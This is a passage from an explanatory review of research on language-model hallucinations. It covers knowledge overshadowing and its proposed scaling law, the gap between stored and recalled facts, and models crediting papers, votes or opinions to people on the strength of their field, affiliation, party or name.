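Fouilhé and colleagues report how often models favoured a denied capital, but only for Pythia, a model family from 2023. For Qwen3 and Ministral-3, they instead traced how the scores of the two answers changed through the layers after a denial. The re-test therefore shows that larger models in one older family handle "not" better, but it doesn't show how often newer models still favour a denied answer.

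## Frequent associations that hide rarer facts

A model can give a wrong answer even when the prompt contains no false statements or unrelated sentences. The question alone may cause the error if one part of it is strongly associated with a common answer and another part points to a rarer one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un", a politician who fits "North Korea" but not "singer".

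Much of the same team had introduced the idea a year earlier in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They argued that a model can combine true statements from its training data into a false one, and called this knowledge overshadowing.

Overshadowing is harder to test than the effect of an added sentence. A researcher can delete an added sentence about Honda and ask the question again, but deleting "North Korea" would change the question. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the model had stored the name of a North Korean singer.

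### Measuring overshadowing

The definition starts with two groups of statements that share some tokens. For example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". Here "Happy" is the shared token, and "New" and "Groundhog" are the distinguishing tokens. If "Happy New Year" is much more common in the training data, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

Zhang and colleagues use three quantities to describe this:

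relative popularity P = number of popular statements ÷ number of rarer statements

relative length L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) ÷ distinguishing tokens

relative hallucination rate R = how often the rarer prompts get the popular answer ÷ how often the popular prompts get it

If each word counts as one token, "A famous singer in North Korea is" has one distinguishing token, "singer", and six shared tokens, so L = (6 + 1) ÷ 1 = 7. Replacing "singer" with "opera singer" would lower L to (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4, because a larger part of the prompt would favor the rarer answer.

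In an invented example, one model gives the popular answer to 90% of the popular prompts and 63% of the rarer ones, so its R is 0.63 ÷ 0.90 = 0.70. A second model gives it to 45% of the popular prompts and 36% of the rarer ones. Its R is higher, at 0.80, even though it gives the popular answer to fewer of the rarer prompts. R also counts only this kind of error, so a model that answers every rarer prompt with some other wrong answer has an R of zero.

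### Training on consistent data

Real training text expresses the same fact in too many ways to count exactly, so Zhang and colleagues made statements from random tokens. Each set had one rarer statement and 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 popular ones, which had different distinguishing tokens but the same answer. No statement contradicted another, so a model that learned the data perfectly would never give the popular answer to the rarer prompt.

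Every set had exactly one rarer statement, so raising P increased the competition without reducing the number of statements of the rarer fact. The researchers also varied L from 1 to 100 and used models with 160 million to 13 billion weights. They describe these models as trained from scratch, but their appendix also mentions fine-tuning Llama-2 on the synthetic data.

They found that R rose in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of P, L or model size. For popularity, the law is:

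R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

Here α sets the slope and P₀ is the popularity ratio at which R would be zero. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to R. The laws for L and model size have the same form but different constants.

The 2024 paper lists rates for a similar experiment and for four fine-tuning tasks in ordinary language. Those tasks used invented facts, such as a psychologist's research dated 2028, so the models could not have learned the answers before fine-tuning. The table shows R for two models when popular statements outnumbered rarer ones by 10 to 1 and by 100 to 1.

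| Task | Llama-2 7B, 10:1 | Llama-2 7B, 100:1 | Mistral 7B, 10:1 | Mistral 7B, 100:1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random tokens | 78.5% | 100.0% | 74.3% | 100.0% |
| Date of an event | 45.7% | 70.5% | 36.6% | 59.4% |
| Place of an event | 51.2% | 74.4% | 49.8% | 70.5% |
| Gender of a person | 57.8% | 68.2% | 50.6% | 75.3% |
| Questions containing "not" | 72.7% | 83.0% | 73.6% | 88.3% |

The rate R increased with popularity P in every row. But at the same P, a single model's rates differ by up to 41 percentage points between tasks, so popularity alone is not enough to predict how often a frequent association will hide a rarer fact.

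Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as overgeneralisation, in which a model applies a common pattern to a case that should be an exception. They support this with a bound on the model's error on new examples of the popular pattern:

error on new examples ≲ training error + 2μ × complexity + √(log(1/δ) ÷ 2m)

The complexity term measures how easily this type of model can fit random noise, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and m is the number of popular statements. With δ at 5%, the last term falls from 0.39 for 10 statements to 0.12 for 100. The factor μ gets smaller as L grows. Having more of the popular statements and longer shared text therefore both help the model learn the popular pattern, which matches the direction of the results. However, the bound does not cover the rarer statement, so it does not prove that learning the popular pattern better must hide the rarer statement.

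### How far the law holds

The researchers tested the law on new cases by using the curves fitted to random tokens to predict R after fine-tuning on tasks about time, location, gender, negation, logic, mathematics and conflicting knowledge. The average relative error was 8.0%. For a true rate of 50%, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 46% or 54%. Predictions based on P and L were slightly worse than those based on model size, which the researchers attribute to phrases in the tasks that resembled the models' earlier training text.

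This is good accuracy for a simple formula, but the tasks used the same range of P as the original experiment. A logarithmic law must eventually fail outside that range because it has no upper limit and gives negative rates when P is below P₀. In the 2024 results for random tokens, Mistral's R rose from 74.3% at 10:1 to 99.8% at 50:1. A logarithmic curve through those two points predicts 111% at 100:1, while the measured rate was 100%.

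An S-shaped curve avoids both problems. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted one to a related problem, the recall of scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, and a verification system checked whether the references existed and matched the details given. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

recall quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ model size + 0.46 × log₁₀ papers on the topic − 5.19)

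The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size is in billions of weights. For a topic with 32 papers, the formula gives a quality of 0.04 for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.35 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with 1.2 million papers, it gives 0.26 and 0.81. The curve is close to a straight line in the middle, where a logarithmic law works well, and flattens at both ends.

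Smith and colleagues measured recall in general, not how often a popular fact replaced a rarer one, so their formula is not a direct substitute for the overshadowing law. Their formula also leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

### Whether larger models hide more

The claim that larger models overshadow more is the weakest part of the law. Within the Pythia family, the 2024 paper's average R for random tokens was 77.3% for the 160-million-weight model and 82.1% for the 2.8-billion-weight model, so a 17-fold increase in size added less than 5 percentage points. At a ratio of 100:1, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest (95.8% against 92.7%). Most of the apparent effect of size comes from comparing Pythia with other families, which differ in more than size.

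Larger models also recall more rare facts. Smith and colleagues looked up the citation counts of the references that each model recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B base model. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts, report that scale reduces the loss of such facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the overshadowing law alongside evidence that larger models know more rare facts.

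These findings can both be true, because a larger model may store many more rare facts but apply a popular pattern too broadly at some stage of training. A user who asks about an obscure person will probably still do better with the larger model.

### Frequency in real training text

In studies of real facts, models recall frequent facts more accurately. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in a training corpus with how well OLMo, an open model, recalled them at six points in its training. OLMo was more likely to recall the more frequent facts correctly, and this relationship appeared early and strengthened over time. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that models make fewer mistakes about who wrote a paper when the paper has more citations.

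The way models learn may explain why frequent associations hide rarer facts. Each time a fact appears during training, it moves the weights a little towards the right answer. Badhe and colleagues describe how a rare fact produces few of these updates, and later updates from common facts can overwrite them.

But these studies measure how common a fact is, while overshadowing depends on how common the fact's competitor is. The 2024 paper looked for competitors by comparing OLMo's answers with Dolma, its public training data. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo named Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions for male AI scientists and none for female ones. Asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo answered Albert Einstein. The researchers counted 11,365 mentions for the affirmative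 form and 7,265 for the negative.

The paper gives only five such examples, which the researchers chose to illustrate the effect. The counts are also hard to interpret. OLMo named Fei-Fei Li despite a count of zero, so the counting method must have missed some relevant text. In the Einstein example, P is only about 1.6, which suggests that the model's difficulty with "not" matters more than the imbalance.

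*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a similar error without requiring matched pairs of statements. Any part of a prompt can be associated with an answer, and the model answers wrongly when one misleading part dominates. In one example, GPT-4o relied on a short sequence of words that was common in training text and missed the right answer, the singer Elvis Crespo.

### What changes inside the model

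Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked overshadowing during training, whereas the experiments above measured it afterwards. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on random-token statements like those of Zhang and colleagues. Each prompt had four shared tokens and one distinguishing token. After every pass through the data, they tested the models on 500 popular and 500 rarer prompts.

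R often rose to nearly 100% early in training and finally fell to 0%. At first, the popular statements accounted for most of the training error, so training mainly improved the model's answers to them. Once the model had learned those, the rarer statements made up a larger share of the remaining error, and the model began to learn them too.

This changes how to read the log-linear law, because the same model can have an R of nearly 100% or 0% on the same data, depending on when someone measures it. Larger models started overshadowing earlier but recovered faster, so comparisons between model sizes also depend on timing. A higher P led to faster recovery too. The total amount of data in this experiment was fixed, so a higher P meant fewer of the rarer facts to learn. Larger datasets slowed recovery.

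The researchers then looked for the model's circuit, the small set of components and connections that most affects a particular answer. They compared the model's internal values for a rarer prompt and a matching popular prompt, estimated how much each connection contributed to the rarer answer's lead over the popular one, and removed the connections with low estimates.

In these circuits, the heads' attention to the distinguishing token closely tracked R. Since the prompt had five tokens, the researchers counted a head as giving that token high attention if it gave it an attention weight above 0.2. These high-attention heads appeared in the circuit as R fell, and some disappeared when it rose.

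In one example, the rarer answer overtook the popular one at layer 5. A head in that layer attended strongly to the distinguishing token and passed information to the layer's MLP. Together they raised the rarer answer's logit and slowed the rise of the popular answer's logit. In the additive account of recall, the distinguishing token now contributed enough to outweigh the shared tokens. However, the evidence is mostly correlational and does not establish that the change in attention caused the recovery.

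Huang and colleagues also tried to recover rarer answers by running only the circuit. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M on invented facts and chose prompts to which it still gave the popular answer. In one case, the first token of the popular answer had a probability of 92% and that of the rarer answer 7%. After they pruned the model to the circuit, the probabilities were 2% and 51%.

This suggests that the full model had learned something about the rarer answer. But the pruning kept connections because they favoured that answer over the popular one, so we should expect some improvement. Applying the same procedure to an answer the model had never seen with that prompt would show how much of the improvement reflects learning. The researchers report only a few cases and leave a full evaluation to future work.

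### Contrastive decoding

Zhang and colleagues propose CoDA, a method for recovering hidden answers without retraining. It compares the model's predictions with and without part of the prompt. In their example, Qwen was asked for a famous African machine learning researcher and answered Yoshua Bengio, who is not African.

CoDA first runs the full prompt and keeps the plausible next tokens, meaning those at least 1% as probable as the top one. It then masks each prompt token in turn and reruns the model. If masking "African" leaves the predictions almost unchanged, the model was probably giving that word too little weight. CoDA also checks whether any tokens are plausible only when the word is present, since the hidden answer may be among them.

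Once it has found the neglected word, CoDA gives each token that is plausible in both runs a new score:

new score = log(probability with the full prompt) − log(probability with the word masked)

Suppose the full prompt gives Bengio a probability of 60% and an African researcher 10%, and masking "African" changes these to 75% and 1% (the numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token). Bengio's score is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22, and the African researcher's is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.01) = 2.30. The African researcher ranks first because that name's probability depends much more on the word "African". For tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt, CoDA instead subtracts a common baseline, taken from the least probable token that the masked prompt favours.

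The researchers compared CoDA with ordinary decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, and with four other methods. One asked the model to reason step by step, another asked it to reflect on several of its own answers, and a third had it choose the most consistent of several answers. The fourth, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of different layers. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

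| Test and model | Ordinary decoding | Best other method | CoDA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proverbs with a changed ending, Llama-2 | 28.8 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Proverbs with a changed ending, Mistral | 31.3 | 36.8 | 42.5 |
| Passages with a changed answer, Llama-2 | 8.5 | 19.2 | 26.8 |
| Passages with a changed answer, Mistral | 12.6 | 19.5 | 27.7 |
| Dates of invented events, Llama-2 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 65.0 |
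| Dates of invented events, Mistral | 39.5 | 51.0 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens, Llama-2 | 20.8 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| Random tokens, Mistral | 21.6 | 34.6 | 49.5 |

CoDA did best on every test, but only the last two tests measure the recovery of rarer facts. In the proverb test, the prompt asks for an unusual ending, such as "thoughts" instead of "words" after "Actions speak louder than". In the passage test, the researchers replaced the true answer in a text with a false one, and the model scored a point for repeating the false one. CoDA's gain on the passage test means it made the models less likely to use their stored facts. It strengthens whatever the masked words contribute, whether or not the resulting answer is true.

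The method had little effect on general ability. With Llama-2, scores fell by 1.8 percentage points on HellaSwag and 1.5 on MMLU, and rose slightly on three other benchmarks.

The 2024 paper tested an earlier version of the method, which reduced Llama-2's R on the dates of invented events from 70.5% to 52.4% at a ratio of 100:1. Repeating the neglected part of the question in the prompt is not a reliable remedy, since it reduced R only to 64.5% at 100:1 and increased it from 50.4% to 55.6% at 25:1.

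A name that CoDA recovers may still be an educated guess. Giving more weight to "African" could favour any African-sounding name, even the name of someone who has never worked on machine learning. The tests with random tokens avoid this problem because a random token contains no clue to its answer.

### Hidden or never learned

If a model gives the popular answer to a rarer prompt, it may have stored the rarer fact but the popular one outweighed it, or it may have learned only that the shared tokens usually lead to the popular answer. R is the same in both cases.

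The training curves suggest that much early overshadowing is of the second kind. When R is near 100%, the model has reduced its error on popular statements but not yet on rarer ones, so the later "recovery" is largely the model learning the rarer facts. Huang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing persists in fully trained models because training on vast and varied text never sufficiently reduces the error on many rare facts.

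CoDA's results with random tokens suggest that some of the rarer facts were present but outweighed. Llama-2's score rose from 20.8% to 46.8% without further training, and the method works only if the distinguishing token has some effect on the predictions. A useful control would replace that token with one the model has never seen in the same context. If the rarer answer still appeared, that would mean the model had linked it to the shared tokens rather than the distinguishing one.

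Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers inside models that had given wrong ones. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on 500 questions about real entities, using three methods to read the middle layers. They counted an answer as readable if its first token scored higher in those layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. The correct answer was readable for a substantial share of the questions the models got wrong.

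They explain such failures by the final margin between the right answer and its strongest competitor, which they split into two parts:

margin = difference in baseline logits + difference in logits due to this prompt

An answer's baseline is its average logit across all the prompts, and common words tend to have higher baselines. Suppose a common wrong answer has a baseline 1.5 points higher than the right answer's, and the prompt favours the right answer by 1 point (invented figures). The right answer's margin is then −0.5, so the wrong answer still scores higher even though the model has used the prompt correctly.

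Word frequency explained only part of the problem. Removing the word-frequency direction from the final vector changed some answers but rarely produced the right one. For most of the models, raising the right answer's support to the level typical of the model's successes made its first token rank highest in most failures. But most of the complete answers were still wrong, so recovering the first token does not show that the model had stored the whole fact.

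The most convincing comparison used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. The entity, the relation and the frequency of the answer were the same in both, so a missing fact probably did not cause the failure. Copying late internal values from the successful run into the failed one increased support for the right answer.

Calderon and colleagues found the same gap between storage and recall in much stronger models. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rarer facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the rarer facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rarer facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

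When a strong model gets a rare fact from Wikipedia wrong, then, the cause is more often failed recall than a gap in its training. But these results don't show that a more popular fact interfered, since recall can fail for other reasons.

In the North Korean singer example, a researcher could name a singer and ask which country they come from. A right answer would be some evidence that the model had stored the link, although the model might have guessed the country from a Korean name. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence that the link was missing, because models often recall a fact in one direction only. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when Calderon and colleagues asked in the original direction, but 74% when they reversed the question.

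## Papers and opinions credited to people because of their field or community

Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That is a real paper in Karpathy's field, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous colleague of theirs, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

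The question about Karpathy contained nothing misleading, so the wrong title must have come from what the model associates with his name. A prompt can also supply an association by mentioning a person's employer, political party or online community. In both cases, the model may credit someone with work or opinions that are typical of their group but aren't theirs.

### Why the model answered at all

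Anthropic researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLP layers using features, internal signals that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then mapped which features strengthen or weaken others. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that Claude declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens this group. Features that respond to familiar people and topics suppress it, which lets the model answer.

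| Person | Question | Does the name suppress the default? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Which sport? | Yes | Basketball |
| Michael Batkin (unknown) | Which sport? | No | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | Name one paper | Yes, with a weaker signal than Jordan's | A paper by other people |
| Josh Batson | Name one paper | No | Declines |

Recognising a name is therefore enough to stop the model from declining to answer, even if it can't recall the particular fact. A model that recognises a basketball player's name can usually recall his sport too, but it often recognises a researcher's name without being able to recall the exact title of a paper they wrote.

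The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. The same change made it invent an answer about Batson. When they weakened those features on the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". Weakening them enough on the question about Karpathy made it decline to answer.

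These tests support the account, but it is still incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Most of the changes that did work required making features much stronger than normal, which suggests that the map leaves out part of the mechanism. The map also explains less about why Claude chose that title than about why it answered at all. The researchers suggest that Claude made a plausible guess based on Karpathy's field, but they didn't trace how it arrived at the paper.

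In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues had already identified related internal features in Google's Gemma 2 2B that distinguish names the model recognises from names it doesn't. They showed that changing these features affects whether the model answers or refuses.

A later, smaller experiment tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in the base version of the same Gemma model, which was not trained to refuse. The experimenter took 4,697 features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same sentence about Michael Batkin, and added them to the Batkin prompt at twice normal strength. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. At five times normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%.

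This is weak support for a switch that detects familiar names. The features active only for Jordan probably include some for basketball, so the experiment may have transferred Jordan's sport to Batkin instead of making Batkin seem familiar. Removing the same features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing an equal number of random features lowered it by about as much.

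### A guess, so far as anyone has shown

The Karpathy answer is an educated guess in the sense defined earlier, although the model guessed from his field rather than the form of a name. It doesn't count as an override because no one has shown that Claude had stored the title of a paper by Karpathy, and the failure occurred on the plain question.

Claude may still have stored relevant information. A researcher could check by asking it who wrote the ImageNet paper. If it named Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, then it had stored a fact that contradicts its answer about Karpathy but didn't use it. The researcher could also give the title of a paper that Karpathy did write and ask who wrote it. A correct answer would suggest that Claude can recall the author from the title but not the reverse, which is a common limitation.

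Mistakes of this kind also reach published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references had always been impossible to match to a real title because of formatting errors and database gaps, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections they examined gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

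In one of the collections, they found that authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match any real researcher than those in ordinary references. The ones who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in real references from the same month and field. A model that invents a title therefore seems more likely to attach a well-known name to it, perhaps because such names appear often in its training text.

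The data can't show how strongly a person's field guides the choice, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a match only if the citing paper was close to the author's existing work. They did this to avoid confusing people who share a name, but it excluded anyone whom a model had credited with a paper far outside their field. The method would also miss the Karpathy error, because it checks whether a title exists, not whether the right person is credited.

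Older models also combined real people with invented work. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were invented, often with real authors' names attached to titles that didn't exist. A reader who recognises the author may not think to check the title.

### Universities and journals in the prompt

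In the Karpathy example, the model had to supply the field itself. Other researchers have added affiliations and venues to the prompt and measured what changed, but most measured how the model evaluated a piece of work rather than whom it credited.

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer-science papers for a given question. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, citation count, authors, and affiliations. When the researchers swapped everything except the titles and abstracts between high-ranking and low-ranking papers, the recommendation changed in 2,328 of 5,940 comparisons (39%). When they gave middle-ranking papers the same details from elite ones, it changed in 22%.

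Telling the model to judge only the content, as two-thirds of the prompts did, doesn't remove the effect. A mild version of the instruction increased the number of changes in the three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger wording reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations more than it reduced prestige's influence on their choices. Some of the changes are due to chance, because the models ran at default settings that make their answers partly random.

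In a pilot with three small models, Jinadu and colleagues estimated how much each detail mattered. The venue had the greatest weight (35%), followed by two measures of the authors' citation records (29% and 19%) and the paper's own citations (14%). The authors' institutions counted for only 3%.

Institutions mattered more when a model acted as a reviewer. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten recent research articles under invented author names and varied the university. The same article received a lower quality score when its author was listed at Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, than at Harvard or Stanford. This held in the physical, biological and social sciences. The two experiments used different tasks and models and showed different accompanying details, so they don't contradict each other, but neither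 supports a general ranking of the cues by importance.

Howell and colleagues also had a model write CVs for the same invented authors. The careers varied greatly with the prestige of the university, and in one respect reversed the pattern in national data on tenure. The affiliation did change what the model attributed to a named person, but every detail was a guess because the people didn't exist.

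Before the experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles, probably because earlier versions or news coverage had appeared in its training text. The researchers reworded the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised them, which was right for a study of reviewing. To test for overrides, they could have kept those six articles unchanged, added a misleading affiliation, and asked the model again who wrote them.

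### Votes and opinions

A politician's party is an obvious cue to their opinions. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) asked models to play each of 710 members of the parliament and vote on 47 proposals from 2024. The models read anonymised speeches from the debate before voting. The researchers scored the predictions with weighted F1, which penalises both missed votes and false predictions and equals 1 when every prediction is right.

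| What the prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B | Weighted F1 |
|---|---:|
| Nothing (always predict the most common vote) | 0.666 |
| Name | 0.681 |
| Name and European political group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name and all personal details | 0.728 |

The name alone improved the model's predictions very little, while the party accounted for almost all of the improvement from personal details. The model had stored some information about some of these people, since it mentioned the correct European group at least once for 150 of the 653 members who belonged to one when given only the name. Adding all the personal details improved its predictions even for those 150.

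These are predictions rather than overrides, because the votes took place after the model's stated training cutoff, but they show where a party label leads to mistakes. The best model, a larger Llama, identified a group's majority position correctly 86% of the time. For the centre-left and liberal groups, whose positions it nearly always got right, most of the remaining errors concerned members who had voted against their group. The smaller model also predicted that members of the same party would vote slightly more alike than they did. A party label that improves average accuracy can therefore still misrepresent members who disagree with their party, and a journalist may be asking about those members.

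*Handle with CARE* (2026) compared models' predicted reactions with real ones in 207 Reddit communities. Naming the community brought the predictions closer to its overall mix of attitudes, particularly for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper measured this for whole communities, so it doesn't show how well a community's name predicts any one member's opinion.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, used 1,821 Reddit conversations to test how a model judges individual users' opinions. They hid a user's last message and asked the model whether that user supported, opposed or was neutral towards DeepSeek, Claude or Llama. They then rewrote the last message from someone else in the conversation and asked again, keeping the user and the topic the same.

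They scored opposition as −1, neutrality as 0 and support as 1. With the original message, GPT-5.2's average inferred stance was 0.179.

| Change to the other person's message | Change in average stance | Relative to 0.179 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 | −4.0% |
| Clearer explanation | +0.031 | +17.5% |
| Added arguments | +0.080 | +44.8% |
| A meme in place of the message | +0.088 | +49.3% |

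A shift of 0.080 would result if eight users in every hundred moved one step, such as from neutral to supportive, and the rest stayed where they were. An increase of 44.8% doesn't mean that almost half of the users appeared to change their minds. The order of the four changes was the same in another 1,200 conversations about nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and the SpaceX share offering.

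Zhang and colleagues show that a model's account of someone's opinion can depend on what another person wrote. A real user might also respond differently to a better argument, so the shift isn't always a mistake, and the researchers don't claim that it is. They never changed the name of the community, so the audit doesn't test affiliation. They also hid the user's own last message, so the audit doesn't show whether the other person's words can outweigh an opinion the user has stated.

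None of these studies first confirms that a model has stored a fact about a real person and then adds a venue, employer or community that suggests a different answer. No published test appears to do this. The experiments with unrelated sentences make such overrides plausible, but it is unknown how often an affiliation causes them.

### When the name outweighs the text

Associations with a name can also change how a model reads a text, which is the reverse of the text changing what the model recalls about the name. Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found this in an earlier generation of models trained to summarise. When an article's subject had a name typical of one country, the summary sometimes gave the person that nationality even though the article didn't support it. The problem was worse in models that reworded the article freely than in those that stayed close to its wording.

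Newer models show a related effect when they judge tone. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person. They chose sentences that made sense with any of the names, such as one that credits a politician with helping to solve a conflict, so the correct label should stay the same when the name changes.

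They measured how much it varied:

inconsistency = average, over all sentences, of the entropy of the labels given for different names

Entropy is 0 if a sentence gets the same label for every name, and 1 bit if half of the names get "positive" and half get "negative". All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages tested. They tended to label sentences more favourably when the name belonged to a left-wing or centrist politician, and less favourably when it belonged to one on the right or far right. Larger models in a family had stronger biases than smaller ones.

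Many of the sentences express their attitude indirectly, so a politician's name may have decided unclear cases more often than it reversed clear ones. Elbouanani and colleagues also found that replacing the politicians' names with plausible fictional ones reduced the inconsistency and, in most cases, slightly improved accuracy. This suggests the models were responding to what they had learned about the real people.

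In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), models played Spanish voters and read identical social-media posts signed by different party leaders. Approval fell most when the signature was that of Santiago Abascal, who leads the right-wing party Vox. This is harder to call an error, because real voters react to names too and a good simulation should show some effect. The content of the posts mattered more than the signature, and Abascal's own posts received the least approval even without a name on them.

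A 2026 experiment examined in more detail how Llama 3.1 8B handled the name Mary Mallon. Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, was a cook and the first person in the United States whom doctors identified as carrying typhoid without symptoms. The researcher described an invented disease outbreak to the model and asked whether the facts justified public-health action. The suspected source was a cook, a waiter or a carpenter, with or without symptoms, and with a positive, negative or unknown test result. Some prompts named the suspect as Mallon.

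Mallon's name made the model more likely to answer yes than 33 common names did, and more likely than the misspellings Mallan, Mallen and Mallun. The evidence still affected the answer, since a positive test counted for more than a negative one. The name's effect was largest after a positive test and smallest after a negative one. In the typhoid scenario, it was larger for a cook without symptoms than for a cook with them, which matches Mallon's history.

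This complicates the additive picture of recall, in which a cue adds the same number of points whatever else the prompt contains. The source of the effect was clear, however, because using activation patching to replace the early internal values at the end of "Mallon" with those from "Mallan" removed all of it.

The researcher also asked what "public health actions" might mean in the typhoid scenario. For ordinary names, Llama put isolating the cook first only after a positive test, but for Mary Mallon it did so even when the test was negative. The name may have changed the model's interpretation of the question as well as its answer. However, this result covers only one person and one model, and the prompt never stated that the suspect was not the historical Mary Mallon.

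### Names that made little difference

Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, provide some evidence against a general effect of names. They tested nine models on 1,742 facts, embedding each one in a short story instead of asking for it directly. For example, a person travels to a country on business and needs to know which official language to use on a form. The traveller's name does not change the correct answer.

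The stories lowered accuracy in all five languages, although larger Llama and Gemma models handled them better than smaller ones. The choice of name had little effect. In English stories, accuracy with common English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese names differed by at most 1.1 percentage points for any model. Replacing invented names with real ones had no consistent effect across models or languages.

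This is consistent with the Typhoid Mary result, because Liu and colleagues used ordinary names that don't point to a particular famous person. It suggests that a name's apparent origin is usually a weak cue when the question is about something else. Accuracy can also stay similar while some answers become right and others become wrong, as happened in the experiments with unrelated sentences. Counting the answers that changed with the name would show whether that happened here.

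### Reporting what a person said

Suppose a user asks where a member of the European Parliament stands on a proposed law. If she has spoken against it, a faithful answer includes the speech and its date. If the model has only stored that her party supports the law, it should give the party's position and add that it has no statement from her. "She supports the law" would present a guess as fact. "She probably supports it, because her party does" is acceptable if the user wants a prediction, because the user can see what it is based on.

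This distinction is still needed when a model has some of the person's own statements. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested nine open models on 5,775 users of a debating website. The models predicted whether a user agreed with a statement, given the user's personal details (such as age, religion and political ideology), earlier positions on other topics, or both. The scores are macro F1, which weights agreement and disagreement equally.

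| Information about the user | Average score |
|---|---:|
| None | 50.5% |
| Personal details | 56.0% |
| Earlier positions | 56.5% |
| Both | 57.8% |

Users' own earlier positions helped only half a point more than their demographic group, partly because the researchers removed positions that closely resembled the one they wanted to predict. The models therefore always had to infer an opinion from different ones. Personal details helped most with politics and religion, while earlier positions were more useful for subjects such as sport and entertainment. On some subjects, adding personal details to the user's own positions made the predictions worse.

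Even with both kinds of information, the best model scored only 63.5%, so a model that presents such a prediction as a person's view will often be wrong. A person's earlier statements on related subjects are better evidence than a party label in some areas, but they still don't establish what the person thinks about the subject in question.

The experiments also suggest some precautions. A system that judges the tone or quality of a text can replace the names and remove the affiliations before judging it, then restore them. A system that reports who wrote or said something can't do that, because the name is part of the answer. It needs to check the attribution against the document itself, since confirming that the title exists or that the author is plausible is not enough.

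### A direct test

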